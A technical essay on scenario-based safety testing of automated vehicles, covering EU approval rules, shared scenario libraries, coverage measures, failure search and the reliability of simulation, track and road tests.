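Engineers can derive many scenarios from what they already know about traffic. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) describes a procedure for manufacturers seeking approval of a fully automated vehicle. They first list the objects in the operational design domain (ODD), such as vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, animals and debris. Then they list what each object might do. A pedestrian, for example, may cross inside a crosswalk, cross outside one or walk along the shoulder. They match each of these events with a suitable response, such as yielding, decelerating or stopping for a crossing pedestrian. Finally, they combine the objects and events with features of the ODD, such as road layout and visibility, to produce scenarios.

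Even this simple procedure would have helped Uber before the Tempe crash, because the Commission's example table has a separate entry for a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk.

Hazard analysis adds scenarios in which the vehicle's own weaknesses matter. Engineers can work back from a crash to its causes, for example from a collision with a pedestrian to a camera blinded by the sun, or forward from a failed part to its effects. Both methods identify situations that engineers can describe and test.

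Traffic law is another source of scenarios. *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024), from France's transport infrastructure and mobility directorate (DGITM), discusses how some rules yield more scenarios than others. A rule such as stopping at a stop sign leads to a fairly simple test. Vaguer rules, such as "do not be surprised and do not surprise others", cover far more situations, including merging from a side road and changing lanes with a motorcycle approaching from behind.

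In September 2024, DGITM brought together officials and technical organisations to list scenarios. They worked through seven themes, including driving-test manoeuvres, crash data, junctions, vulnerable road users and politeness. Their list includes a child running into a junction after a ball, a cyclist legally riding against the traffic and a motorcycle filtering between lanes. It also included scenarios that existing lists lacked. This supports using expert groups, but it also suggests that another group would find situations this one missed.

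### Scenarios from recorded driving and crashes

Recordings can reveal situations that no expert thought of and show how often they occur. Zlocki (2019), from the German engineering company fka, described a PEGASUS database that took in data from field tests, test drives and accidents. It produced logical scenarios with a distribution for each parameter, from which engineers could derive concrete scenarios for simulators and test tracks.

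Software extracts cut-ins from sensor recordings by first computing a track for each road user, with its position and speed at every moment. It then places the tracks on a lane map and searches for the pattern of a cut-in. Mühlenstädt and Bause represent each moment as a graph whose points are road users and whose links describe how they relate, for example as neighbours or as leader and follower. A cut-in occurs when a neighbour becomes the leader. The software can then measure the gap, speeds and duration of every cut-in in the recordings.

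This search finds only patterns that someone has defined. Clustering avoids that limit by grouping recordings with similar movements, and engineers then work out what each group represents. Mühlenstädt and Bause trained a neural network to place similar traffic scenes close together, using the public Argoverse 2.0 driving data and the CARLA simulator. A scene far from the others may show a rare situation or a tracking error, such as one lorry that the software recorded as two cars, so someone has to check it.

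Crash reports concentrate on dangerous situations but often lack exact speeds and positions, and they leave out cases where someone braked in time. Driving recordings can measure these near misses precisely but contain few crashes.

Engineers need to know how often a scenario occurs to judge its risk. Hungar calculates the risk from this frequency, the likelihood of a crash and the severity of that crash. In his illustration, cut-ins with a narrow gap carry the highest total risk, but not those with the very narrowest gap, because they are rarer. He noted in 2018 that few valid data existed on how often each scenario occurs. A library assembled from expert lists alone cannot supply these data.

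### Generated scenarios and implausible ones

Generative models can add situations that are missing from both recordings and expert lists. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 31 studies and ten earlier surveys. Large language models can turn a written description into a scenario that a simulator can run. Other models learn from recorded traffic and generate new movements for cars and pedestrians. Some produce camera video, and recent ones try to produce matching camera and lidar data.

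A language model may also write a scenario that reads well but breaks the laws of physics, and Zhou and colleagues warn of movements that no vehicle could make. Engineers can catch many of these errors automatically by rejecting scenarios in which cars overlap at the start, leave the road without cause or brake harder than their tyres allow. The cut-in with a deceleration of 20 m/s² would fail the braking check.

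It is harder to judge whether people would behave as the scenario describes. A pedestrian could stop in the middle of a road, turn round three times and run at a car, but a system that fails this test may still be safe. Engineers can compare generated behaviour with recordings and reject whatever looks too different, but too strict a filter will remove the rare situations they wanted the model to provide. The European Commission says that the parameters of critical scenarios should not be limited to values already in databases.

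Companies have not solved this problem. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed specialists at nine companies in six countries. One said that critical scenarios generated by AI or optimisation methods could become unrealistic, and another found realism hard to assess in images and lidar data. None described an established way to decide when a set of scenarios was realistic or complete enough. Nine people are too few to represent the industry, but Zhou and colleagues also found that researchers lack standard measures of scenario quality.

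### Formats and tags

Companies can exchange a scenario only if their software interprets the file in the same way. ASAM, an industry association, maintains two widely used families of formats. OpenDRIVE describes the road network, including lanes, markings and signs. OpenSCENARIO describes what happens on the road, such as when a car starts to change lanes. One version of OpenSCENARIO uses XML and is mainly for scenarios that are ready to run. The other is a programming language called DSL, in which engineers can also state ranges and conditions. The DSL specification cites the PEGASUS method and the six-layer model.

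A scenario file, like a computer program, can contain mistakes. Hungar points out that no reasonably complex program works correctly the first time, so engineers have to test the scenarios too. For example, if car C starts changing lanes only after it has passed car L, the file may run without errors but will not test the intended cut-in.

Users also need tags to find the right file among thousands. A company designing an automated driving system for motorways might search for "motorway", "cut-in" and "heavy rain". This works only if contributors agree on what counts as heavy rain. The UK standards body BSI has published PAS 1883, which lists the features that describe an ODD, and BSI Flex 1889, which defines a structured form of plain English for describing scenarios.

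ISO has a series of standards on test scenarios. ISO 34501 defines terms, ISO 34502 gives a framework for evaluating safety with scenarios, ISO 34503 covers ODD descriptions, and ISO 34504 covers scenario categories and tags. The newest, ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025), covers how to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases for systems at Level 3 and above.

### The main shared libraries

Several countries have built scenario libraries for more than one company to use. The libraries differ in where their scenarios come from and what outsiders can do with them.

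| Library | Operator | Content | Access or intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Pool (UK) | University of Warwick's WMG department, with the company Deepen AI | More than 250,000 scenarios for various ODDs when it opened to the public in 2022 | Users earn credits by contributing scenarios |
| ADScene (France) | Industry initiative that uses IRT SystemX's MOSAR platform | Scenarios from recorded driving, accident statistics and experts | Online service for industry and authorities |
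| SAKURA (Japan) | Project of the car makers' association JAMA | Catalogue of critical scenarios, with a database of parameter limits | Preparing cases for a test platform |
| StreetWise (Netherlands) | Research organisation TNO | Scenarios and parameter distributions from recorded driving | Safety assessments with TNO's partners |
| scenario.center (Germany) | fka | Scenarios from recorded traffic | Service for developers and testers |
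| Chinese use cases | CATARC's data subsidiary | Situations from Chinese roads | Cooperation with Safety Pool |

Safety Pool calls itself the largest public library, but the number of scenarios is a weak measure of coverage. It holds 250,000 scenarios, about as many as the single cut-in above would produce with twelve values for each range. A library of 500 well-chosen logical scenarios could cover more kinds of traffic than one with 250,000 similar concrete ones. IRT SystemX's *ADScene, a scenario database for the validation of automated driving* (2023) names the database's sources but does not give the number of scenarios.

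The number of Safety Pool users is also unclear. Innovation News Network's *World’s largest scenario database for automated vehicles opens to public* gives more than 450 enrolled organisations. The University of Warwick's *China welcomes world’s largest scenario database for autonomous vehicle safety* gives more than 200, and another Warwick page gives more than 150. These figures may count different things or come from different dates. Enrolled organisations may also not have contributed or run a scenario.

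Authorities want different things from these libraries. Warwick says that UK regulators will use Safety Pool for type approval of automated driving systems. DGITM reports that Japan's database should provide numerical limits for what counts as reasonably foreseeable, such as how suddenly another car might cut in. Singapore's transport authority worked with TNO and Nanyang Technological University on its own list in 2020. In 2018, the US road safety agency NHTSA published about 50 functional scenarios based on an analysis of what happened before crashes, but it did not set the values that decide whether a system passes.

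The EU-funded SUNRISE project developed a common access point for searching several databases with different origins, so no single library has to hold everything. This makes scenarios easier to find, but a French scenario and a German one may still define the same manoeuvre differently.

### The EU minimum set

Annex III, Part 1 of the 2022 EU regulation contains a minimum set of scenarios for fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer must use those relevant to the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD).

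| Situation | What the regulation specifies |
|---|---|
| Changing lanes | The scenarios and parameters in UN Regulation No 157, on automated lane keeping |
| Turning and crossing | Traffic with priority should not normally have to slow down; the limits assume a reaction time of 1.5 s and braking of at most 3 m/s² |
| The vehicle ahead brakes fully | The ADS avoids a collision, unless another vehicle has cut in |
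| A vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian enters the lane ahead | The ADS avoids a collision if the time to collision exceeds a calculated limit |
| A pedestrian or cyclist crosses on an urban or rural road | At up to 60 km/h, the ADS avoids anyone in clear view who crosses at no more than 5 km/h on foot or 15 km/h by bicycle; if the person was hidden, it reduces the impact speed by at least 20 km/h |
| Entering and leaving a motorway | The ADS matches the traffic when entering and does not slow unnecessarily before the exit lane |
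| Passing a toll station | The ADS chooses the correct gate and keeps to the speed limits |
| Automated valet parking | The relevant situations above, adapted to low speeds and poor visibility, with special attention to children and prams |

A manufacturer may use different parameters if it documents its reasons and shows that the vehicle remains free of unreasonable risk. It must support those choices with monitoring data from vehicles in service.

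The list covers only some of the situations a vehicle will meet. The crossing requirement, for instance, applies to pedestrians moving at up to 5 km/h, a normal walking pace, so it doesn't cover a child running after a ball. For faster pedestrians, the ADS may switch from avoiding a collision to reducing its severity only if the manufacturer can show that this makes people safer. The regulation also requires manufacturers to generate further scenarios for reasonably foreseeable critical situations and to document how they generated them.

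The Commission sorts scenarios into nominal, critical and failure scenarios. Nominal scenarios are foreseeable situations in normal operation, such as a pedestrian using a crosswalk in daylight. Critical scenarios involve rare conditions or system weaknesses that call for an emergency response, such as the same pedestrian appearing suddenly against a low sun. In a failure scenario, part of the vehicle or ADS stops working, for example when the camera fails as the pedestrian steps onto the road.

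These categories depend on the system as well as the road. A low sun may be critical for a car that relies on cameras to detect a pedestrian but have little effect on one that also uses lidar. A shared library can store the sun's angle and the pedestrian's path, but the scenario's category may differ from one vehicle to another.

For automated valet parking, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added more detailed tests. In one, testers place an object at up to eight points along the system's route, including behind a curve and on a ramp. The object is the size of the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and can request additional scenarios within the operational design domain (ODD).

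### Secrecy and local traffic

Sharing scenarios can let a company learn about a hazard from another company rather than from a crash. It also gives authorities a common basis for comparing systems. One specialist whom Song and colleagues interviewed said developers rarely share comparable results, sensor configurations or test procedures.

Companies may want to keep their scenario libraries private because collecting and checking scenarios costs money, and a collection of difficult ones may reveal where a company's system has struggled. *Safety Pool Announces 100,000 Self-Driving Test Scenarios Ready For Download*, an article republished by Deepen AI, says that Waymo and most other leading developers have treated their libraries as proprietary, and argues that companies should not compete too much on safety. Its writer is an investor in Deepen AI, which helps run Safety Pool, but the argument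 does not depend on that interest.

Safety Pool tries to overcome this reluctance with credits. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the scheme scores each contribution for individuality and validity, and that contributors can spend their credits on access to other scenarios. This rewards companies for sharing something new, but it may do less to encourage them to share their most valuable scenarios, because a company could earn credits with unusual situations that its rivals would find easy.

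Traffic also differs between countries. At the start of Hungar's cut-in scenario, car C can be up to 45 m/s faster than car E. If E is driving at 22 m/s, C can be driving at 241 km/h, which is possible on a German motorway without a speed limit but far less relevant in the Netherlands. Scholtes and colleagues assume that signs have the meanings given by German traffic law and the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, to which the United States is not a party. Safety Pool's work with CATARC's subsidiary is meant to add situations from Chinese roads.

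Countries can still share much of the work. Cars cut in almost everywhere, so a library can store the manoeuvre once and record speeds, gaps and frequencies separately for each country. DGITM takes a similar approach to collision scenarios, starting with how two road users move and then adding the local surroundings. This works less well for a crowded shopping street, where the surroundings are a reason for a vehicle to be cautious even before anyone steps out.

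### Tuning to a published test

If a manufacturer knows the exact speeds and distances in a test, it can adjust its system to pass without making the system safer in other situations. This is especially easy with a learned component because the manufacturer can add the published scenarios to the training data. SMIRK's team withheld its verification images from developers, but an authority cannot do the same with scenarios printed in a regulation.

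A regulator can publish a general scenario and choose its parameter values later. DGITM suggests that regulators list families of functional or logical scenarios, while manufacturers identify and justify the most severe cases in each family. Testers would then pick concrete scenarios at random. A manufacturer would know that its car will face a cut-in, but not whether the gap will be 5 metres or 8, so it would have to make the system work across the whole range.

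Randomly chosen test values do not stop a manufacturer from tuning its system to the scenario family itself. A car could handle every cut-in well but fail when a cyclist swerves around an open door. Authorities can therefore keep some scenarios secret, and the 2022 EU regulation allows them to test situations beyond its own list. A manufacturer that fails a secret test will want to see the scenario and reproduce the failure, after which it is no longer secret, so authorities need a steady supply of new scenarios. These could come from a shared library or from reports from vehicles in service.

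DGITM also assumes in its proposal that a system that copes with the most severe scenario in a family will cope with the milder ones. This is reasonable for braking distance, because a car that can stop from 60 km/h can also stop from 40 km/h. The assumption is less safe for a learned component. For example, testing with faster or more distant pedestrians might not have exposed the problem SMIRK's monitor had with the road worker. Testers therefore need to draw some scenarios from the middle of the range as well as its edges.

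DGITM states that passing every scenario on a regulator's list does not prove that a system is safe. If it did, the regulator would become responsible for choosing the right scenarios, whereas EU law requires the manufacturer to consider everything reasonably foreseeable. DGITM would use the list mainly to look for omissions in the manufacturer's analysis. If the design does not account for a listed scenario that could occur in the system's ODD, the authority has good reason to doubt the rest of the analysis.

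## Choosing which scenarios to run and measuring coverage

Even one logical scenario contains more concrete versions than testers can easily run. Suppose engineers describe a pedestrian crossing with ten parameters, such as the car's speed, the height of the sun and the colour of the pedestrian's coat, and allow five values for each. This gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, concrete scenarios. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) reports that a 30-second scenario took 20 to 25 seconds to simulate. At that rate, one computer would need six to eight years to simulate them all.

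A thousand computers could finish in under three days. But an eleventh parameter would multiply the work by five, and a library may hold hundreds of logical scenarios, so testers have to choose which cases to run.

### Testing every pair of values

Combinatorial testing is based on the idea that most failures depend on only a few parameters at once. Engineers can test every pair of values, so that a low sun appears with a dark coat in at least one test, with a fast car in at least one, and so on. If there are ten parameters with five values each, any two of them have 25 pairs of values. Each test contains only one of those 25, so the engineers need at least 25 tests. They do not need many more, because each test covers 45 pairs at once, one for every two parameters.

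Mathematicians call such a set of tests a covering array. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, list the best known limits on its size. For parameters with five values, 25 tests are enough for up to six parameters. With ten parameters, the smallest possible set lies within these ranges:

| Combinations that must all appear | Smallest possible number of tests |
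|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 29–36 |
| Every combination of three | 145–185 |
| Every combination of four | 725–1,245 |
| All ten parameters | 9,765,625 |

Pairwise testing can miss failures that need three conditions. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians only when the sun is low, the road is wet and the pedestrian is wearing a dark coat. Any three parameters have 125 combinations of values, and 36 tests can cover at most 36 of them. At least 71% of the combinations therefore go untested, possibly including the dangerous one.

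*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports that one or two factors caused most of the software failures it studied, and nearly all involved six or fewer. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), for instance, traced roughly 40% of failures in a web server to a single value, such as a file name that was too long. They knew of no failure that needed seven factors. NIST concludes that testing all combinations of four to six factors can be "effectively exhaustive".

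That conclusion comes from conventional software, where a programmer might write a rule with two conditions and get one wrong. A detector combines thousands of pixel values, and nobody has written down the conditions under which it fails. It may also fail between the values chosen for testing. If engineers test the sun at 5 and 15 degrees above the horizon, even testing every combination will not reveal a problem that occurs only at 10 degrees. Pairwise testing is a useful start because it needs relatively few tests, but the evidence from web servers does not justify stopping there with a learned component.

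### Ways of counting

Coverage is the share of relevant situations that a set of tests exercises, given a stated way of counting them. The result depends heavily on what engineers decide to count.

| Measure | What engineers count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ODD attributes | Conditions from the operational design domain that appear in the tests | Rain, night, a roundabout |
| Parameter bins | Intervals of each parameter that the tests have used | Car speeds from 30 to 35 km/h |
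| Behaviours and rules | Actions of road users, or traffic rules that the tests put to use | A pedestrian turns back; the car has to yield |
| Scene types | Arrangements of road users that software finds in a graph | The car ahead leaves the lane at a junction |

de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, measure ODD attributes with tags. They count how many scenarios of each category carry each tag, but they stop counting at a chosen number n, so that a thousand sunny cut-ins cannot make up for a lack of rainy ones. Suppose a small library contains these scenarios:

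| | Daylight | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 8 | 0 | 2 |

If n is 5, the cells contribute 5, 3, 5, 5, 0 and 2, or 20 out of a possible 30, so coverage is 67%. If one scenario per cell is enough, coverage rises to 83%. The empty cell is more informative than either percentage because engineers can see from it that they need to collect scenarios of pedestrians crossing in rain. Filling it would not guarantee a scenario of a pedestrian crossing in rain at night, because the formula counts each tag separately.

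de Gelder and colleagues applied the measure to more than 200,000 scenarios from HighD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. With ten categories and 18 tags, coverage was 100% for n = 10. For n = 100, their counts give about 97%. The gaps were in rare combinations: the data contained only 13 cases in which the car merged into an occupied lane while another vehicle changed lanes to the left. HighD contains only cars and trucks, so the 100% describes motorway traffic as seen in these recordings and has no bearing on pedestrians.

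Measuring coverage by parameter bins can make it look even higher. Chandra Shekar and Arab divided five parameters into 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 bins, ran 1,024 simulations and reported 100% coverage because every bin appeared at least once. Nine well-chosen runs would have given the same result. The bins form 15,120 combinations, and 1,024 runs can cover at most 6.8% of them. They also reported testing 87% of the combinations they had identified as critical, which is a more useful measure if that list is sound.

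*WM-Cov* (2026) brings pairs into the score. Its formula is

coverage = α × (weighted average for single dimensions) + (1 − α) × (coverage of selected pairs),

where the dimensions include the ODD, interactions between road users, risk and behaviour, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If tests cover every single value but only 20% of the pairs, the score is 60% for α = 0.5 and 92% for α = 0.9. A reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell these choices apart from better testing.

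Engineers can also measure coverage by counting what road users do. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) simulated a car on a straight two-lane road with one to five pedestrians, who used six methods to decide when to cross. Some crossed at random, while others reacted to the car or planned ahead. The more capable pedestrians more often stepped into the car's path when it could still avoid them. With few pedestrians on the road, however, they covered fewer situations, partly because each test ended as soon as such a conflict occurred. Choosing pedestrians by coverage alone would therefore have favoured the random ones in those tests.

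### Finding scene types in recordings

Measuring coverage on a large scale requires software that recognises situations in recordings. In February 2026, Mühlenstädt and Bause defined 18 scene types by hand, each a graph of two to five road users. They searched for these in 17,000 Argoverse scenes recorded by test vehicles in six US cities, and in 2,050 scenes they generated in the CARLA simulator. The scene types accounted for 62% of the road users in the two datasets.

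The comparison between the datasets is more useful than that total. A vehicle left the lane in front of another at a junction in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% (about six) of the simulated ones. Simple following was more common in the simulator, at 42.3% against 31.8%. Even within scene types found in both datasets, the simulated data sometimes lacked common speeds. In one type, it had few neighbouring vehicles travelling at 12 to 15 m/s. A developer could use these results to decide which scenarios to add, although matching Argoverse would not make the simulations representative of traffic elsewhere.

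Graphs work well for positions and lanes, but many conflicts also depend on what a camera records. Labelling one scene by hand takes 10 to 15 minutes, according to *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025). The team, from Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro, used 90,000 scenes from an operational fleet and 68 types of conflict from a large US study of human driving. They trained a vision-language model, which processes images and text, on 8,000 labelled scenes and had it label 80,000 more. They then trained a much smaller model, also called SCOUT, to predict those labels from data the car's perception software had already computed.

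The team compared both models on 2,000 scenes using the F1 score, which combines the share of reported conflicts that are correct with the share of actual conflicts the model finds. The large model scored 0.84 and SCOUT scored 0.80, but SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 for the large model. On one graphics processor, that would reduce the time for 90,000 scenes from about 72 days to less than eight.

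A mostly automated tool produced the labels that Yildiz and colleagues treat as human-made, so the scores partly measure agreement between programs. Errors matter most for rare conflicts. If a model wrongly reports a certain conflict in 0.1% of scenes, 90,000 scenes will contain 90 false examples of it. The conflict will then count as covered even if the fleet has never encountered it. Someone should therefore check the examples of every rare type by hand.

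### Full coverage and safety

Coverage usually measures what was tested, not how the system performed. A car that hits the pedestrian every time has the same coverage as one that always stops in the same tests. High coverage makes it less likely that engineers forgot a listed condition, and an authority can use coverage to find gaps in the testing. High coverage is evidence of safety only when combined with the test results, and only for situations that resemble the tests.

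A good average can hide a weakness, as SMIRK's poor performance on road workers showed. Engineers therefore need a result as well as a count for each cell of a coverage table.

The choice of scenario categories also affects measured coverage. De Gelder and colleagues found that about 75% of the driving time in their data belonged to at least one scenario. Adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would have raised this to 100%. That addition is reasonable, but they point out that a category as broad as "driving on a motorway" could also produce 100% while omitting a relevant vehicle's path.

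They leave the choice of suitable thresholds to future work. Aviation has the same gap. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) reports that guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, requires complete and representative data but does not specify how to quantify either property.

### Estimating what a library lacks

A coverage percentage needs a list of everything that should be in the library, and nobody has a complete list of traffic situations. Statisticians can still estimate how often a vehicle will meet something new. They use the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which also bears Alan Turing's name:

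chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ f₁ / N

Here N is the number of recorded events and f₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once. If 40 types appear once in 10,000 events, the chance that the next event is of a new type is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%. If we remove one event from the recordings, the other 9,999 lack its type only if that type is one of the 40 that appear once. This is true of 40 of the 10,000 events, so the next event should have about the same chance of being new.

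*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's mean squared error can reach about 0.62/N. For 10,000 events, that is a typical error of 0.8 percentage points, twice the estimate. This is the worst case over all possible distributions, and the error is usually much smaller when few types appear only once.

A more serious problem is that the method requires independent events from an unchanging source. A fleet that happens to pass the same carnival procession five times in one day will record that type five times, so it will not count towards f₁ and the estimate will be too low. An estimate from Phoenix also does not apply to Boston in winter. Engineers cannot apply the formula to a list that experts wrote either, because the experts did not draw their scenarios at random from traffic.

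Tracking errors can push the estimate the other way by creating types that appear only once. *NOVA* (2026) applies the formula to AI-generated discoveries and, because some may be invalid, treats the result as an upper limit on the chance of a valid new one. Engineers could do the same, or remove the errors before counting.

One example of a situation is rarely enough to test a learned component. A single recording of a wheelchair user on a crossing does not show how often the detector fails in that situation. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the Good–Turing approach from types of situation that have never appeared to those with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. This gives a better idea of how often the vehicle will encounter situations for which engineers have little evidence.

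Engineers can also calculate in advance how many events they need to record to capture rare types. A type that makes up a share p of all events is absent from n independent events with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a type that occurs once in 1,000 events, about 3,000 events give a 95% chance of recording it. If there are 100 such types, a 95% chance of recording all of them requires about 7,600 events. For a type that occurs once in 10,000 events, there is a 37% chance of missing it in 10,000 events. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses a related calculation for highway traffic.

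*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that a poor data collection strategy may never lead to full coverage, however much data engineers collect. A fleet that stays in its depot whenever it snows could drive for years without recording any snow.

### Searching for failures

To find failures faster than random testing does, engineers give each test a criticality score for how close it came to a crash, then search for tests that come closer. One common measure is time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. Another is post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a point and another reaching it. For example, if a pedestrian leaves a car's path and the car reaches the same point 0.8 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds.

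No single measure captures every danger. A car three metres behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, but it will probably crash if the car in front brakes hard. Engineers should also check scores against the recorded events. For one scenario, Chandra Shekar and Arab list a collision with a minimum distance of 30 metres and rate the risk as low. The minimum distance in a collision is zero, so at least one of these entries must be wrong or describe something else.

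An optimisation method first simulates a varied set of concrete scenarios and records the lowest time to collision in each. It then changes the most critical ones slightly, for example by narrowing the gap of a cut-in from 9 to 8 metres, and runs them again. It repeats this until it finds a crash or runs out of computing time. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, contrasts such guided searches with sampling and combinatorial testing, which do not use earlier results to choose the next test.

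The score has to exclude tests that no car could pass. Otherwise, the search will soon produce unavoidable collisions, such as hitting a pedestrian who appears one metre ahead of a fast car. The score also has to discourage absurd behaviour. In Franco-Vivo's simulation, the pedestrians that planned ahead tried to minimise a weighted sum of their distance from the car, their time on the road and the number of times they changed direction. Penalising changes of direction kept them from zigzagging in front of the car.

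Optimisation can get stuck near the first failure it finds and produce hundreds of versions of the same crash. Engineers can reduce this by starting from a covering array. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) uses an array for discrete parameters and then searches continuous ones such as speed. *ComOpT* (2021) also combines the two approaches. In tests of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, ComOpT found cases where the car hit crossing pedestrians or could not make a simple right turn.

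Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way to reach a failure. At every step of a simulation, an algorithm chooses small disturbances, such as a sensor error or a change in a pedestrian's speed. It receives a large reward for causing a crash and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance. Suppose one crash requires ten independent sensor errors, each with a chance of 1 in 100, and another requires a pedestrian to speed up suddenly (1 in 1,000) just as the detector misses a frame (1 in 20). The first has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and the second 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the rewards should steer the algorithm towards the second. Researchers first used the method on a collision avoidance system for aircraft. The method depends on realistic probabilities for the disturbances. If engineers underestimate how often errors occur together, the search may miss a common failure.

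### From crashes in tests to a crash rate

The share of runs that end in a crash during a search is a poor guide to how often a car would crash in traffic. In Chandra Shekar and Arab's tests, a vehicle using CARLA's built-in autopilot crashed in 127 of 1,024 runs (12.4%). The rate was 17.4% in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists and 7.4% in those with other vehicles. The same car would probably have had higher crash rates if the test set had included more high speeds and short distances.

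Importance sampling corrects for this. Testers deliberately run dangerous situations more often than they occur, then give each result a weight:

estimated crash probability = (1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here N is the number of runs, and I(xᵢ) is 1 if scenario xᵢ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The scenario occurs in traffic with probability p(xᵢ), and the testers select it with probability q(xᵢ).

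Suppose cut-ins with a very narrow gap make up 0.1% of cut-ins in traffic, but testers use them for half of 1,000 runs:

| Cut-ins | Share in traffic | Share in tests | Weight | Runs | Crashes | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very narrow gap | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 500 | 100 | 0.2 |
| All others | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The car crashed in 10% of the tests, but the weighted estimate is 0.2/1,000, or two crashes per 10,000 cut-ins. If the car meets two cut-ins an hour, that is one crash every 2,500 hours. Testers who drew cut-ins at random from traffic would have needed about 500,000 runs to see 100 crashes.

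The weights also show how fragile the estimate is. A single crash among the ordinary cut-ins would have raised it elevenfold, to 22 per 10,000. With zero crashes in 500 ordinary runs, the crash rate for these cut-ins could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, 30 times the estimate. The testers therefore need many more ordinary runs or another good reason to believe these cut-ins are safe.

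Engineers cannot apply these weights directly to crashes found by an optimiser, because each scenario it chooses depends on earlier results and q is usually unknown. They can instead use the optimiser to find dangerous situations, then draw new tests from a distribution that favours those situations but still includes all the others. They also need p, which has to come from recorded traffic. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* includes a step in which engineers determine how many times per hour of driving the vehicle will encounter each scenario. Without those frequencies, engineers can still use a list of crashes to help them repair the vehicle, but not to support a claim about its crash rate.

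### When companies stop testing

In July 2026 interviews, Song and colleagues asked practitioners how their companies decide when to stop testing. Some practitioners used coverage and performance measures, and one compared results with requirements set before the tests began. Two relied partly on engineering experience when the measures left the answer unclear. Two others said that time and resources also limited how much they tested.

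None of the nine participants described an established way to tell when coverage was sufficient. However, seven of them came from the researchers' existing contacts, and the study relied on what participants said, without inspecting any test records. Other companies may have better methods, but most of the participants worked for large firms, so a widely accepted method would probably have come up.

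Two practitioners looked for saturation, the point at which a car has driven far enough and keeps behaving as expected. A company could use the Good–Turing estimate to make part of this judgement explicit. For example, it could decide before testing that new situation types must make up less than 0.1% of events, and calculate the figure separately for each city and season. It would still have to decide whether 0.1% is low enough, which depends on how dangerous the unseen situations might be. One practitioner organised this evidence into a formal safety argument but still found it hard to decide what "safe enough" meant.

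## Simulation, test tracks and public roads: when a test result can be trusted

A test result is useful only if the real car would behave the same way on the road. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 19 metres ahead. If the brakes begin to act after 0.3 seconds and slow the car at 8 m/s², it stops after 16.2 metres, 2.8 metres short of the pedestrian. Engineers can test this scenario with recordings, in a simulator, on a track or in traffic, and the results may differ.

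### Replayed recordings

In open-loop testing, engineers feed recorded sensor data to the software, and nothing the software does changes the recording. If a test car met a pedestrian behind a van, engineers can replay its camera images and measure how soon a new detector finds the person. The light, the clothing and the sensor noise are real, and engineers can repeat the test with the same frames after every retraining.

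Replaying a recorded drive cannot show whether new software would have stopped the car, because the recorded images do not change when the software brakes. Suppose the software brakes half a second earlier than the driver did. By the time the driver brakes, the car should be 1 metre further back and 14 km/h slower than the images show. The software may therefore brake harder than it would need to on the road.

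### Closed-loop simulation

In closed-loop simulation, the simulated world responds to the car. If the car brakes early, the next image shows the pedestrian from further away, and the pedestrian may stop or hurry across.

Some simulators give the planning software a list of objects with their positions and speeds. This tests the decision to brake but bypasses the detector. Others generate camera images and lidar data, so they also test the detector, although on artificial input. A practitioner told Song and colleagues that object lists can often represent traditional rule-based systems, while learned systems increasingly depend on large amounts of sensor data.

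The result also depends on the model of the pedestrian. If simulated pedestrians always freeze when they see a car, the car will seem safer than it is.

### Real hardware, tracks and roads

Early simulations usually run on ordinary computers. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the simulator to the computer that will go into the car, running its final software. If the detector takes 70 milliseconds longer on that computer, the car travels almost another metre before it brakes. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a complete car drives on a track or a test bed and brakes for a virtual pedestrian, which tests real brakes without endangering anyone. Song and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners, eight of whom described using some combination of these methods. Practitioners don't always use them in a fixed order, and may return to simulation when the software changes.

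On a test track, the car's own cameras must detect a physical target. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, includes a version of the van scenario in *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026). A child dummy moves out from behind two parked vehicles at 5 km/h while the car approaches at 10 to 60 km/h. The test grid has 36 cells, which combine six speeds, three points of impact on the car's front, and day or night conditions.

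A learned detector may recognise a test dummy more or less easily than a real child. The European Commission therefore requires dummies to match real road users in the characteristics relevant to the sensors. Track tests are also slow to set up, and teams cannot produce fog or low sun on demand.

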